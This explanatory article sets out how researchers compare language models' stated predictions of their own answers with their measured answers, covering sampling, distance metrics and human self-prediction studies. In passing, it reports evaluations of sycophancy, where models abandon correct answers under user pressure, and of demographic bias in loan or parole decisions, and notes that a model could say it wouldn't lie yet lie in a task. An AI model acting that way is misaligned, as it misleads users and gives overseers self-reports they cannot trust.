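# How language models predict their own answers and other people's: stated and revealed distributions

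## What is being compared when a model predicts itself and predicts people?

Large language models generate the text in chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers can ask a model to predict how it would respond to a question, how people would respond, or how AI systems in general would. They can check the prediction by putting the question to the model many times, to a sample of people, or to a range of AI systems, and counting the answers. If models predicted themselves accurately, developers could learn a good deal about a new system by asking it. Psychologists made the same kind of comparison with people long before, and in several well-known experiments people predicted their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own.

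### Why a model has a distribution of answers

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose a model is asked whether it is acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings, and must answer Yes or No. If it puts 70 per cent on "No" and 30 per cent on "Yes", about seven in ten fresh conversations will end in "No". That 70/30 split is the model's revealed distribution for the question.

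The split depends on a setting called temperature. The model computes a raw score *z* for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all tokens. At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures favour the leading answer: the 70/30 split becomes roughly 84/16 at T = 0.5, and as T approaches zero the reply is "No" every time. At T = 2 it flattens to about 60/40. A revealed distribution therefore belongs to a model at a given temperature and with a given wording of the question, and a prediction about it makes sense only for those conditions.

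For a one-word reply, researchers can sometimes read the distribution from the token probabilities. When the model writes out its reasoning first, they usually have to estimate the distribution by sampling replies, because the probability of a final "No" is a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Sampling adds noise. With 30 replies and a true rate of 50 per cent, the standard error of the measured rate is about 9 percentage points.

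Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, put 300 questionnaire items to each of 25 models, 30 times per item, always in a fresh conversation and at temperature 1.0. For the seven models that expose their token probabilities, the average sampled score correlated at .999 with the score computed from those probabilities. So for short answers on a rating scale, sampling and reading token probabilities are nearly interchangeable for estimating the average, though they may still differ on the shape of the distribution.

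Training also affects the spread of a model's answers. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many writers who disagree with one another, and its probabilities reflect some of that disagreement. Post-training, the later stage that turns the text predictor into an assistant, tends to concentrate probability on the replies it rewards. An assistant may give the same answer 99 times in 100 to a question that divides the public 60 to 40. Post-training also teaches the model how an assistant talks about itself, which may not match how the model answers. Contreras suggests, as one possible mechanism, that post-training produces a coherent "helpful assistant" self-description without forcing the model's behaviour to fit it.

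### The quantities, and which pairs to compare

Five quantities come up again and again in this research. The table uses the question about lying to a friend.

| Quantity | How researchers obtain it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revealed distribution | Ask the model many times, or read its token probabilities | 100 separate replies to "Is it acceptable?" |
| Stated distribution for itself | Ask the model for percentages | "If you got this question 100 times, how often would you say Yes?" |
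| Stated distribution for people | Ask the model for percentages | "What percentage of American adults would say Yes?" |
| Simulated distribution for people | Tell the model to answer as a member of the group, many times | 100 replies to "Answer as an American adult would" |
| Human data | Run a survey or an experiment | The share of surveyed American adults who said Yes |

To find out whether a model predicts itself well, researchers compare its stated distribution for itself with its revealed distribution. To find out whether it predicts people well, they compare its stated distribution for people with the human data. The simulated distribution also goes up against the human data, but there the question is whether a model can stand in for survey respondents, and a model might do that badly while estimating the percentages well, or the other way round. Comparing the revealed distribution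 with the human data measures how far the model resembles people, which involves no prediction at all. And the gap between what a model states for itself and what it states for people shows only that it places itself apart from them. Whether it is right to do so depends on the two measured distributions. (How to put a number on the distance between two distributions is a matter of its own.)

The terms "stated" and "revealed" come from economics. A stated preference is what a person tells a surveyor, such as that she would pay ten dollars to protect a lake. A revealed preference is what an economist infers from what she buys. Economists have long been wary of survey answers because respondents don't have to act on them. The analogy with models is a little loose, since a model's revealed distribution often consists of answers to questions too. A model could predict perfectly that it will answer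 "No" to a question about lying and still lie when a task gives it the opportunity.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) gives an example that compares a stated probability with a revealed rate. The researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 the opening of a Python function that finds how deeply parentheses nest, and sampled five completions. One of the five called a built-in function from the researchers' list, a rate of 0.20. When asked in a separate query for the probability that its code would call one, the model answered 0.92. Five completions is a tiny sample, but if the true rate were 0.92, only about two in ten thousand such samples would contain one or no completions that called a listed function. Zeng and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. The model reasoned that `max()`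 is the idiomatic choice, so the code would very likely use it. That is a sensible estimate for Python code in general, but it did not match the model's own completions.

A model can answer a question about itself with a fact about some wider class. Researchers therefore add a third subject besides the model and people. In the generic-agent question, they ask what capable AI systems in general would answer, using the same wording as the question about the model itself. For a model, "others" can mean people, whose writing makes up much of its training data, or other AI systems, whose behaviour is probably closer to its own. A model can predict one group well and the other badly.

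### What people do when they predict themselves

The template for these comparisons is Epley and Dunning (2000), *Feeling "holier than thou"*. They started from the familiar finding that people consider themselves kinder and more generous than their peers. This cannot be true on average, because the people rating themselves are also the peers being rated. People might be too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves, and we can tell which only from a record of what they then do.

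One of their studies used a flower sale at Cornell University, where students sell daffodils every year for the American Cancer Society. About a month before the sale, the researchers asked a classroom of students (some 250, according to a blog post, *science behind holier than thou* (2010)) whether they would buy a daffodil and how likely their peers were to buy one. *The paradox of knowing* (Dunning, 2013) reports that 83 per cent said they would buy one and that they expected 56 per cent of their peers to, but after the sale 43 per cent had. The signed bias (predicted rate minus measured rate) was +40 points for the self and +13 for peers, so the students overestimated both rates, their own by three times as much.

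Other situations gave the same pattern. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players can cooperate or betray the other, 84 per cent of participants said they would cooperate, and 61 per cent did. Participants predicted that 64 per cent of others would cooperate. Before a US presidential election, 90 per cent of eligible students in a psychology class said they would vote. Peers who had seen some relevant information about them predicted 67 per cent, and 61 per cent voted. Epley and Dunning trace part of the difference to base rates, which are how often people in general do something. Their participants readily used base rates to predict others but were unwilling to use them to predict themselves.

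A prediction can be accurate in more than one sense, as the human studies show. In one of the voting studies, peers' predictions of whether a person would vote, based on just five pieces of information about that person, correlated at .48 with actual voting, compared with .51 for people's predictions about themselves. So self-predictions, though inflated, sorted voters from non-voters about as well as a near-stranger's predictions did. Another experiment that Dunning describes tested whether people adjust their predictions to circumstances. A research assistant spills a box of jigsaw pieces, and the onlooker is either alone or in a group of three. Students predicted no drop in their own likelihood of helping, which they put at about 90 per cent in both cases. For other people they predicted a fall from 72 per cent alone to 50 per cent in the group, and the real rates fell from 50 per cent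 to 23 per cent. Their estimates for others were far too high, but they got the size of the drop nearly right.

Findings about students may not carry over to models, for two reasons. First, the bias is not universal even among people, so a model may not share it. At a summer school on Mallorca, children from more individualist countries such as Britain gave away fewer sweets than they had predicted, while children from more collectivist countries such as Spain gave away about as many as they had predicted. Second, the argument from averages does not apply when a model predicts that it will be more honest than people. That prediction may be correct, because the model's developers trained it to be honest. The argument applies again when a model compares itself with other AI systems, since the models in a set cannot all be more honest than the set's average.

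Accuracy about oneself also depends on the topic. Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, had 165 participants rate their own personalities and collected ratings of them from four friends and up to four strangers. Her self-other knowledge asymmetry model predicts that people judge themselves better on traits that are hard to observe, and that others judge them better on traits that are highly desirable or undesirable. To measure the traits independently of these ratings, she gave the participants an IQ test, observed who took charge in a leaderless group discussion, and filmed them giving a two-minute speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies (Washington University in St. Louis, *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds*, 2010). In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010), she reports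 that self-ratings were more accurate for anxiety and self-esteem, and friends' ratings for intelligence and creativity. There was no difference for talkativeness and assertiveness, although she had expected people who know someone well to be better judges of overt behaviour. A single figure for the accuracy of people's self-knowledge would hide these differences between traits, and a single figure for a model would hide differences between topics in the same way.

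### Privileged access

A language model has what philosophers call privileged access when it can use information about itself that an equally informed outside observer cannot. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with the example of a hungry person, who knows she is hungry without checking her face, while everybody else has to go by her expression, her words or some physiological measurement. The paper also gives a strict version, which requires that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and that the model can, because its internal states encode it.

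Psychologists had already found that a person can give a fluent and even correct account of herself without such access. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses using prior theories about what plausibly causes what, and that their explanations are correct when the theory happens to fit.

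Another of their studies is closer to the problem with models. They had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, with or without certain descriptive passages, and asked how those passages affected the scene's emotional impact. The passages had no detectable effect. Readers who had seen them reported that they had an effect, and readers who had not seen them predicted nearly the same pattern of effects, so having read the passages added almost nothing to the reports. How much this shows about introspection in general is still disputed. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study misidentify the proper targets of introspection.

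A model can be right about itself without privileged access, and the simplest way is to use a base rate. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers change in only 5 per cent of cases when the prompt is slightly edited. The model can predict "no change" every time and score 95 per cent without knowing which edits matter. General knowledge of how language models behave can also make its predictions fairly accurate, and so can cues in the text. Aoki and colleagues describe an example involving text cues. Comsa and Shanahan had reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own sampling temperature after writing a sentence, which looks like reading an internal setting. Song and colleagues then found that the model's report followed the style of the sentence. It generally reported a high temperature after a request for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after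 a request for a "factual" one, whatever the real setting was. A different model given the same prompt and sentence guessed the temperature just as well.

To show privileged access, researchers need both a correct self-prediction and a rival predictor to compare it with, and the value of the comparison depends on what information the rival has. An evaluator who can query a model a thousand times is too strong a rival, because they will know its revealed distribution better than any single self-prediction could convey. Beating an observer who knows nothing about language models proves little, because that rival is too weak. Most tests on models have used a rival between these extremes, such as another model given the same question or a forecast based on other models' measured behaviour. If such a rival predicts as well as the model does, the self-prediction is not evidence of privileged access,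 though it may still be useful to an evaluator.

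## How are stated and revealed distributions measured and compared?

To judge a self-prediction, researchers need a measured behaviour, a prediction of it and a formula for the distance between them. They fix a question and its possible answers, record how the model answers, and ask it in a new conversation to predict its own answers. They then ask it to predict a different subject's answers, and score the results. Each step involves a decision that can reverse the conclusion, even if the model doesn't change.

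### Fixing the question and its answers

A survey question comes with its options, such as "a lot", "somewhat", "not much" and "not at all", but behaviour in a task needs more definition. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared the predictions and behaviour of nine models on nine evaluations, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. They measured a rate for each "condition". In their test of sycophancy, a condition is one subject from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model answers 20 questions on the subject, the user insists each time that a different option is correct, and the rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons.

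The definition of the measured event also determines what knowledge a good prediction requires. If the event is a "Yes" or a particular tool call, the model only has to predict its own response. If the event is a correct answer, the prediction also requires knowledge of the subject, so a poor prediction about a chemistry question may result from a lack of chemistry knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar classify only four of their nine evaluations as measuring a response alone.

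Some replies fit none of the options. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) counts an invalid response as a possible outcome in its coin-toss example, alongside heads and tails. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) discards invalid outputs. Suppose a model replies "Yes" 45 times and "No" 15 times, and refuses 40 times. Its rate of "Yes" is 45 per cent of all replies but 75 per cent of the valid ones. If the model predicted 50 per cent without being told which rule applied, its error would be 5 percentage points under the first rule and 25 under the second.

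### Obtaining the revealed distribution

The quickest method is to label the options A, B, C and D, read the probability of each letter as the next token, and rescale the four numbers so they add up to one. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, measure what they call a model's behaviour distribution this way. The method takes one query per question and adds no sampling noise. For earlier models, it was often the only sensible method. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that models such as GPT-3 followed instructions so poorly that researchers could not make sense of their free text and ranked the options by probability instead.

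An assistant, however, may begin its reply with "Sure" or "I'm sorry" instead of a letter. If the four letters together hold only 3 per cent of the probability, rescaling still produces a full distribution over A to D, even though the model would rarely give any of those replies. *My Answer is C* (2024) reported that first-token probabilities did not match the answers that instruction-tuned models wrote out, and *Look at the Text* gives an example from Llama2-7b-Chat. Both results come from older models. In Contreras's seven models, sampled and token-based scores agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the problem can be small when a model reliably replies with the rating alone. Researchers can check for a mismatch by sampling a few dozen full replies and comparing them with the first-token probabilities.

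Reasoning creates a more fundamental difference, because the probability of an answer is then the sum over lines of reasoning mentioned earlier. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) gives the formula:

p(a | Q) = Σ p(c | Q) · p(a | Q, c),

where Q is the question, a an answer and c a complete line of reasoning, and the sum runs over all possible lines. Imagine that half of a model's lines of reasoning argue for "Yes" and half for "No", and that after either one the model gives the matching answer 98 per cent of the time. Someone who reads the token probabilities at the end of one reply sees 98/2 or 2/98. The revealed distribution is 50/50. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) measured how concentrated token probabilities are on tasks with fixed answers and found that they were more concentrated when the model reasoned step by step. Token probabilities read after one line of reasoning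 will therefore tend to exaggerate how settled the model is.

Switching reasoning off makes the one-query method possible again, but the method then measures a different behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar treat the same model with and without reasoning as two models and never mix their data. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about its own record with reasoning on and refused the same question with reasoning off. Reasoning also does not reliably make a simulated distribution more like the human one. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), two Qwen 3 models that reasoned before answering did not consistently match survey data better, and sometimes did worse.

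Sampling works with any model, even one whose developer hides the token probabilities, but it takes many queries. Kambhatla and colleagues drew five replies per question at a temperature of 0.7, which turns a 70/30 split into about 77/23. In a separate procedure, they asked the model five paraphrases of the question instead of repeating it. The spread across paraphrases also reflects the model's sensitivity to wording, so it can differ from the spread across repetitions of a single wording.

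Five replies give a rough estimate, which can only take the values 0, .2, .4 and so on. The standard error of a rate p measured from n independent replies is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of .2, this is about .18 with five replies and .04 with 100.

### Asking for the stated distribution

Researchers ask the model for its prediction in a fresh conversation so that it can't count its earlier answers or adjust its prediction to be consistent with them. A typical question, from Blandfort and Pawar, begins "Out of 100 situations like this, in how many would you", names the action, and asks for a whole number from 0 to 100. For a question with several options, the model writes a percentage for each. Kambhatla and colleagues ask three times, average the lists and rescale any that don't add up to 100%.

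The question can come with more or less information. Blandfort and Pawar give the model a description of the situation in one version, its own measured rates on other conditions in another, and the exact test questions in a third. In the third version, the model predicts its behaviour on each of up to 20 questions separately, and the average is its prediction for the condition. The model may misinterpret a description and assume milder situations than those in the test. Providing the exact questions largely prevents such misunderstandings on single-turn tests. On long tasks with tools, the model is given only the opening and has to guess what would follow.

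For the generic-agent question, changing only the question's subject may not be enough, because the description before it may also address the model as "you". Blandfort and Pawar therefore ran another version that removed references to the model itself from both the description and the question.

When the question is about people instead of the model, it is harder to change only one thing. A survey splits 60/40 because people disagree with each other, though most of them might give the same answer if asked again a minute later, whereas a model's answers split 60/40 because the same model answers differently on different occasions. "How often would you say Yes?" is therefore about repeated answers from one model, while "What percentage of adults would say Yes?" is about a population. A model could do better on the second question only because population percentages are easier for it to estimate,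 perhaps because its training text contains so many surveys.

In a paired comparison, the model reads two situations and says in which one it would be more likely to act, instead of giving a number. Since a model may favour whichever option comes first, Blandfort and Pawar ask an even number of times and swap the order on half the runs. The same precaution applies to the answers that make up a revealed distribution. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a list experiment, which survey researchers use for embarrassing topics. The respondent says only how many items on a list apply, and the researcher compares lists with and without the sensitive item, so that individual replies don't reveal whether it applies. The method recovered no signal in the development data for the four evaluations they tried it on.

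When models rate their confidence with numbers, they mostly repeat a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer exam, arithmetic and common-misconception questions and to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common values made up between 78.2 and 92.1 per cent of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 on 68.4 per cent of the questions and was right on 79 per cent of those.

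Dai and Wang then changed the rating scale and measured how well the ratings separated a model's right answers from its wrong ones, relative to its performance on the task. GPT-5.2 scored .95 on a scale of 0 to 20, .92 on the usual 0 to 100 and .84 on 0 to 5. The improvement from 0–100 to 0–20 was statistically significant for every model. When models were asked for a number between 60 and 100, their ratings stayed bunched near the top. Dai and Wang studied confidence in single answers, so the advantage of the 0–20 scale may not hold for predicted rates of behaviour.

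Rounding to the nearest five shifts a prediction by at most 2.5 points, which is small compared with the gaps this research reports. Predicting the same number for every condition is a bigger problem, because the predictions then don't rank the conditions. In Blandfort and Pawar's sycophancy test, Llama-3.3-70B, a model from 2024, predicted 0 per cent for every subject.

### The distance between two distributions

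For one question, the simplest measure is total variation:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|,

where p(i) and q(i) are the shares of option i. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 when they have no option in common, and it equals the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) points out that it treats all disagreements between options equally, however far apart the options are. A model that says "often" where people say "sometimes" scores as badly as one that says "often" where people say "never".

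The Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. It is the least total distance that answers must travel to turn one distribution into the other. For K ordered options one unit apart,

W(p, q) = Σ |F_p(j) − F_q(j)|, with j running from 1 to K − 1,

where F_p(j) is the share of answers at option j or below. Studies often divide by the length of the scale, as *ChronoCulture* (2026) does, so that questions with four options and questions with ten are comparable. Total variation is itself the special case in which every move from one option to another costs the same, as *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) explains, which makes it the natural choice for unordered options such as the names of parties.

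A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. The question is "How often is it acceptable to lie to spare a friend's feelings?", and its four ordered options are scored from 1 to 4.

| Distribution | Never | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealed | .88 | .10 | .02 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.40 |
| Stated for itself | .60 | .25 | .10 | .05 | 1.60 | 0.86 |
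| Stated for people | .40 | .30 | .20 | .10 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Human survey | .35 | .30 | .20 | .15 | 2.15 | 1.06 |

The distances come out as follows:

| Pair | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|
| Stated for itself, revealed | .28 | .46 |
| Stated for itself, human survey | .25 | .55 |
| Stated for people, human survey | .05 | .15 |
| Revealed, human survey | .53 | 1.01 |

Whether the model's stated distribution is closer to its own answers or to the human survey depends on the distance measure. Total variation is the share of answers that would have to move for two distributions to match. By this measure, the stated distribution is closer to the survey (.25) than to the model's own answers (.28), which could suggest that the model describes people when asked about itself. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the answers have to move. It puts the stated distribution closer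 to the model's own answers (.46) than to the survey (.55), so it doesn't support that conclusion. Most of the moves needed to match the model's own answers are one step, from "rarely" to "never", while most of those needed to match the survey are two or three steps.

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), which tests models as stand-ins for human decision-makers in business experiments, splits the gap between two distributions into a difference in average and a difference in spread. In our example, the self-statement's average is closer to the model's own answers (0.46 away) than to the survey (0.55), but its spread is much closer to the survey (0.20) than to the model's own answers (0.46). This split shows that the model gets its own position roughly right but greatly overstates how much its answers vary.

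Researchers should therefore choose the metric before they see the data, according to what the options mean, and should distrust a conclusion that holds under only one metric. Even for ordered options, the Wasserstein distance assumes that the steps between them are equal. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the steps on a scale need not be equal in substance, and the step from "never" to "rarely" may well matter more than the step from "sometimes" to "often". *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects more broadly that the choice of metric can be arbitrary. Its example is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure from information theory, which changes when the two distributions are swapped. In the table, the divergence of the revealed distribution from the self-statement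 is about 0.21. The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the self-statement gives "often" 5 per cent and the model never answers "often".

A cruder measure checks only whether two distributions have the same most likely answer. All four rows above have "never" as their most likely answer, so they agree perfectly by this standard despite their differences. The measure is useful when the top answer is what users will see, as it is at a temperature of zero. For ordered options, Liu and colleagues also use a softer version, 1 − |i − i′|/(K − 1), where i and i′ are the positions of the two top answers, so a miss by one step lowers the score less than a miss by three.

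The shape of the target distribution also affects the score, so a distance means little without the score of a guess that gives every option the same percentage. When Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely a model's stated distribution matched their answers, Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. The Mongolian answers were spread almost evenly over the options, so any flat list of percentages would have scored well. In the made-up example, a guess of 25 per cent for every option has a total variation of .15 from the survey, which is closer than the model's self-statement but not as close as its statement for people.

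### Scores across many questions

With many conditions, each having one measured rate y(i) and one predicted rate ŷ(i), researchers have three further measures. The correlation,

r = Σ (ŷ(i) − mean ŷ)(y(i) − mean y) / √[Σ (ŷ(i) − mean ŷ)² · Σ (y(i) − mean y)²],

shows whether the predictions rise and fall with the behaviour. The mean absolute error, Σ |ŷ(i) − y(i)| / C for C conditions, gives the typical size of a miss. The signed bias, which the flower-sale study gave for a single rate, becomes an average, Σ (ŷ(i) − y(i)) / C, and is negative when a model understates its rates.

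Suppose a model gives in to pressure in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of cases in three situations. If it predicts 40, 50 and 60 per cent, the correlation between its predictions and its behaviour is 1, but the mean absolute error is 30 points and the bias is +30. If it predicts 20 per cent each time, the bias is zero and the mean absolute error is under 7 points, but its predictions don't distinguish between the situations, and the correlation is undefined (Blandfort and Pawar count such cases as zero). The first set of predictions is more useful to an evaluator deciding which situations to test, and the second to one who needs to know how often the behaviour will occur.

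The second model in this example does only as well as a constant guess, and Zeng and colleagues designed their skill score to account for this possibility. They subtract the score of a dummy predictor from the model's score. The dummy uses the overall distribution of the model's behaviour but not the particular question. For a Yes/No prediction it always gives the more common outcome, and for a rate it gives the average. The model described earlier, which scores .95 by always predicting "no change", therefore has a skill of zero. If a model's answers change in half the cases, the dummy scores .50, so a model score of .95 gives a skill of .45.

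When the dummy scores .95, even a perfect predictor can only reach a skill of .05, so a low skill may mean that the dummy already predicted most of the behaviour. A positive skill is not evidence of privileged access without further controls, such as partial correlation.

### Separating real gaps from noise

Even a perfect predictor would not correlate at 1 with noisy measurements. The share of the variation in measured rates that is real is called their reliability:

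reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of the noise).

The noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, is the square root of the reliability of the measured rates. If the true rates have a standard deviation of .15 across conditions, and each is estimated from 20 replies at a rate near one half, the reliability is about .64 and the ceiling about .80. A model whose predictions correlate at .40 with the measured rates has reached half the ceiling.

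Nobody knows the true rates, so Blandfort and Pawar estimate the ceiling by simulation. They use the measured rates and sample sizes to generate 300 pairs of simulated repeat measurements for each model on each evaluation, correlate the members of each pair, average the correlations, and take the square root. The measured rates already contain noise, so this probably sets the ceiling slightly too high. They leave out a model's results on an evaluation when the reliability is below .5. This excluded several models' results on DiscrimEval, which tests whether decisions on loans, jobs or parole depend on the applicant's demographics. The DiscrimEval score is a difference between two rates, so it has the noise of both. With 50 replies for each rate and both rates near one half, its standard error is about .10. In the excluded cases, the standard deviation of the scores across conditions was .11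 to .19.

They also leave out models that never showed the behaviour, because there is then no ranking to predict. This omission is unavoidable for a correlation, but it excludes the cases in which a model correctly says "I would never do this". Only error and bias can measure the accuracy of those predictions.

Sampling noise also inflates distances. Suppose a model's true split is 50/50 and the model states exactly that. A revealed distribution measured from five replies will still be, on average, about .19 away from the stated one in total variation. In the lying example, the self-statement was .28 away from the model's answers and .25 away from the survey. If the revealed distribution came from 100 replies, the .28 has a standard error of about .03, which is as large as the difference between the two distances.

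Human data are also noisy, especially for small groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with groups of 15 and 350 respondents. A percentage near 50% has a standard error of 13 points in the smaller group and under 3 points in the larger. To account for this noise, the paper draws 1,000 new samples with replacement from each group's real answers and recomputes the Wasserstein distance to the model each time. The model's distribution stays fixed, so the resulting interval covers uncertainty about the people but not about the model.

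A good reference point for simulated answers is the distance between two halves of the same human sample. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) found a Wasserstein distance of .05 between halves on a questionnaire about belief in a just world, and .03 on one about gut feelings. Simulated answers were on average .19 and .07 from the human data. These distances depended heavily on how the researchers set up the simulation. On the first questionnaire, the central 95 per cent of configurations ranged from .04 to .36. The best were about as close to the human data as the two human halves were to each other, but a researcher who tried only one configuration could have reported almost any distance in that range.

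### When a mismatch is not an error

Some mismatches would remain even with unlimited samples and an ideal metric, and Wagner and Abend argue that many of these are not errors by the model. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and a model has to predict single tosses. If it always predicts heads, it is right 60 per cent of the time. If it predicts heads 60 per cent of the time, to match the coin, it is right 52 per cent of the time (.6 × .6 + .4 × .4). A model that aims for accuracy should therefore put all its probability on heads, which makes its output distribution 100/0 even when it correctly believes the odds are 60/40.

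According to Wagner and Abend, one reason post-training concentrates a model's answers is that it rewards single responses. A model earns the most reward by putting all its probability on the best response, although developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the earlier model. Researchers who treat token probabilities as the model's confidence often find that assistants are overconfident. Wagner and Abend call that reading a "category error", since the probability of giving an answer is not meant to match the probability that the answer is correct. To learn what the model believes about the world, they recommend asking it to state the probabilities. They do not claim that current models state them well, only that training can improve such statements without changing what they are meant to express.

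They make a similar point about populations. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10 per cent said that the Earth is flat. A model whose answers matched the survey would say the Earth is flat in one conversation out of ten. It would be better for the model to say every time that most people accept that the Earth is round and some do not. So a large distance between a model's own answers and a human survey may be appropriate, and so may a distance between the model's answers and what it states about people.

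The argument is about what an ideal answerer would do. It does not establish that a particular model's answers are concentrated for this reason, because a bias toward option A would also concentrate them. Nor does it justify a wrong self-prediction. When a researcher asks how often the model itself would say "Yes" in 100 conversations, the revealed distribution is the correct answer because the question is about the model's own output.

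A model that answers as a typical member of a group, and aims to be right, should choose the option it believes is most common in that group. Its answers may be far more concentrated than its stated percentages, but the top option should be the same. Models often fail this test. Liu and colleagues found that the top option in the answers differed from the top option in the stated percentages on 37 per cent of the questions in the World Values Survey, averaged over three models, two of them from 2024. The difference between predicting an answer and stating a distribution cannot explain these mismatches. Some may be near-ties, because the stated percentages were rather flat and a small change could put another option on top. A preference for particular answer letters could explain others.

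## Can models state how their own answers are distributed?

Researchers have tested this in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some tell a model to act as a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, then check whether it can state that distribution and draw from it. Others give the model an ordinary question and ask how its answers would be distributed. The coin prompt contains the correct percentages, but in the second test no text contains them, because they are a fact about the model.

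A model's correct answer about a coin's bias is not evidence that it can predict its own replies. Suppose a model is told to simulate a coin that lands heads 30 per cent of the time, but it says "tails" every time. "30 per cent" correctly describes the coin but poorly predicts the model's replies. Coin experiments do show how far a model's output can differ from a number it has just read or written.

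### Drawing from a distribution in the prompt

In an early comparison, *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) asked eleven open-weight models of that year multiple-choice questions, such as how likely a fair die is to land on face 2. They called the reply the "stated answer". They also gave each model a short text that described the die and ended with "The die lands on face", then measured the probability of each number as the next token. They called this distribution the "revealed belief".

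For a single fair die, the larger models almost always chose the correct probability of one in six, but their completions favoured face 1. The bias toward the first option was stronger when the options were plain letters. Llama-3-70B preferred "Left" to "Right" even when they were described as equally likely, and putting "Right" first did not produce an equally strong preference for "Right", so the labels mattered as well as the order.

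The stated answers were sometimes worse than the completions. When the text disclosed that a roll was even and greater than 2, ten of the eleven models chose a wrong probability at least 95 per cent of the time. In nine of the eleven, the completions were off by no more than 17 percentage points on any face. Most of the models could therefore use the information to continue a text but not to answer a question about it. The completions may not express a belief about dice, however. People who write about dice don't invent the rolls evenly, so a good text predictor might favour some faces.

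Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, removed this ambiguity by telling models outright to produce a distribution. They prompted each model to reply "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and made 100 separate calls for each value of p. All eight models tested almost always gave "0" when p was a little below 50 per cent and almost always gave "1" when it was a little above. At p = 45 per cent, for example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "1" in 2 of the 100 calls.

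The switch overrode strong preferences for particular words. When Yang and Zhang offered Gemini "sun" and "moon" at 50 per cent each, it chose "sun" 98 per cent of the time. They then lowered the probability of one word in each of eleven pairs to 49 per cent and listed that word first, and Gemini never chose it. The stated probabilities affected Gemini's choices, but only through which one was higher.

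Wagner and Abend defend concentrated answers on the grounds that a model guessing the toss of a biased coin should always guess the likelier side, but that defence doesn't apply here because the instruction asks for a spread of answers. Yang and Zhang also built a problem in which the model has to work out for itself that a spread is needed. A fragment of genetic material matches genes A and B equally well, and 1,000 other fragments have already been assigned to A and 1,500 to B. The model must assign this one so that the totals reflect the true activity of the two genes. All five models tested reasoned that they should answer "A" 40 per cent of the time, but they answered "A" in almost none of the calls.

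### Why the right number doesn't produce the right draws

A language model has no dice to roll. The randomness in its replies comes from the software that draws each token. To reply "1" in 45 per cent of calls without reasoning first, a model has to give the token "1" a probability of .45. At a temperature of 1, the score of "1" must then be lower than the score of "0" by

ln(.55/.45) ≈ 0.2.

A rate of 2 per cent corresponds to a score difference of ln(.98/.02) ≈ 3.9. To write "45 per cent", the model only needs high scores for the tokens that spell it out. The model produces its answer and its stated percentage at different places in the text, and it can get one right without the other.

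Raising the temperature helps little. Doubling it halves the difference in scores, which would raise the rate from 2 to about 12 per cent, still far below 45. Yang and Zhang set Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum allowed, and the replies still switched at 50 per cent. Reasoning can make the problem worse. If the model writes that "0" is more likely and that it will therefore answer "0", the final token is nearly certain. Answers would then vary only if the model's reasoning reached different answers on different calls.

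Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with a single correct answer teaches models to avoid spreading their replies, but they did not test this. Mondal and colleagues found some indirect support when they compared each model with its base version, a text predictor that has not had instruction training. The base version's completions were always at least as close to the true distribution, and often closer.

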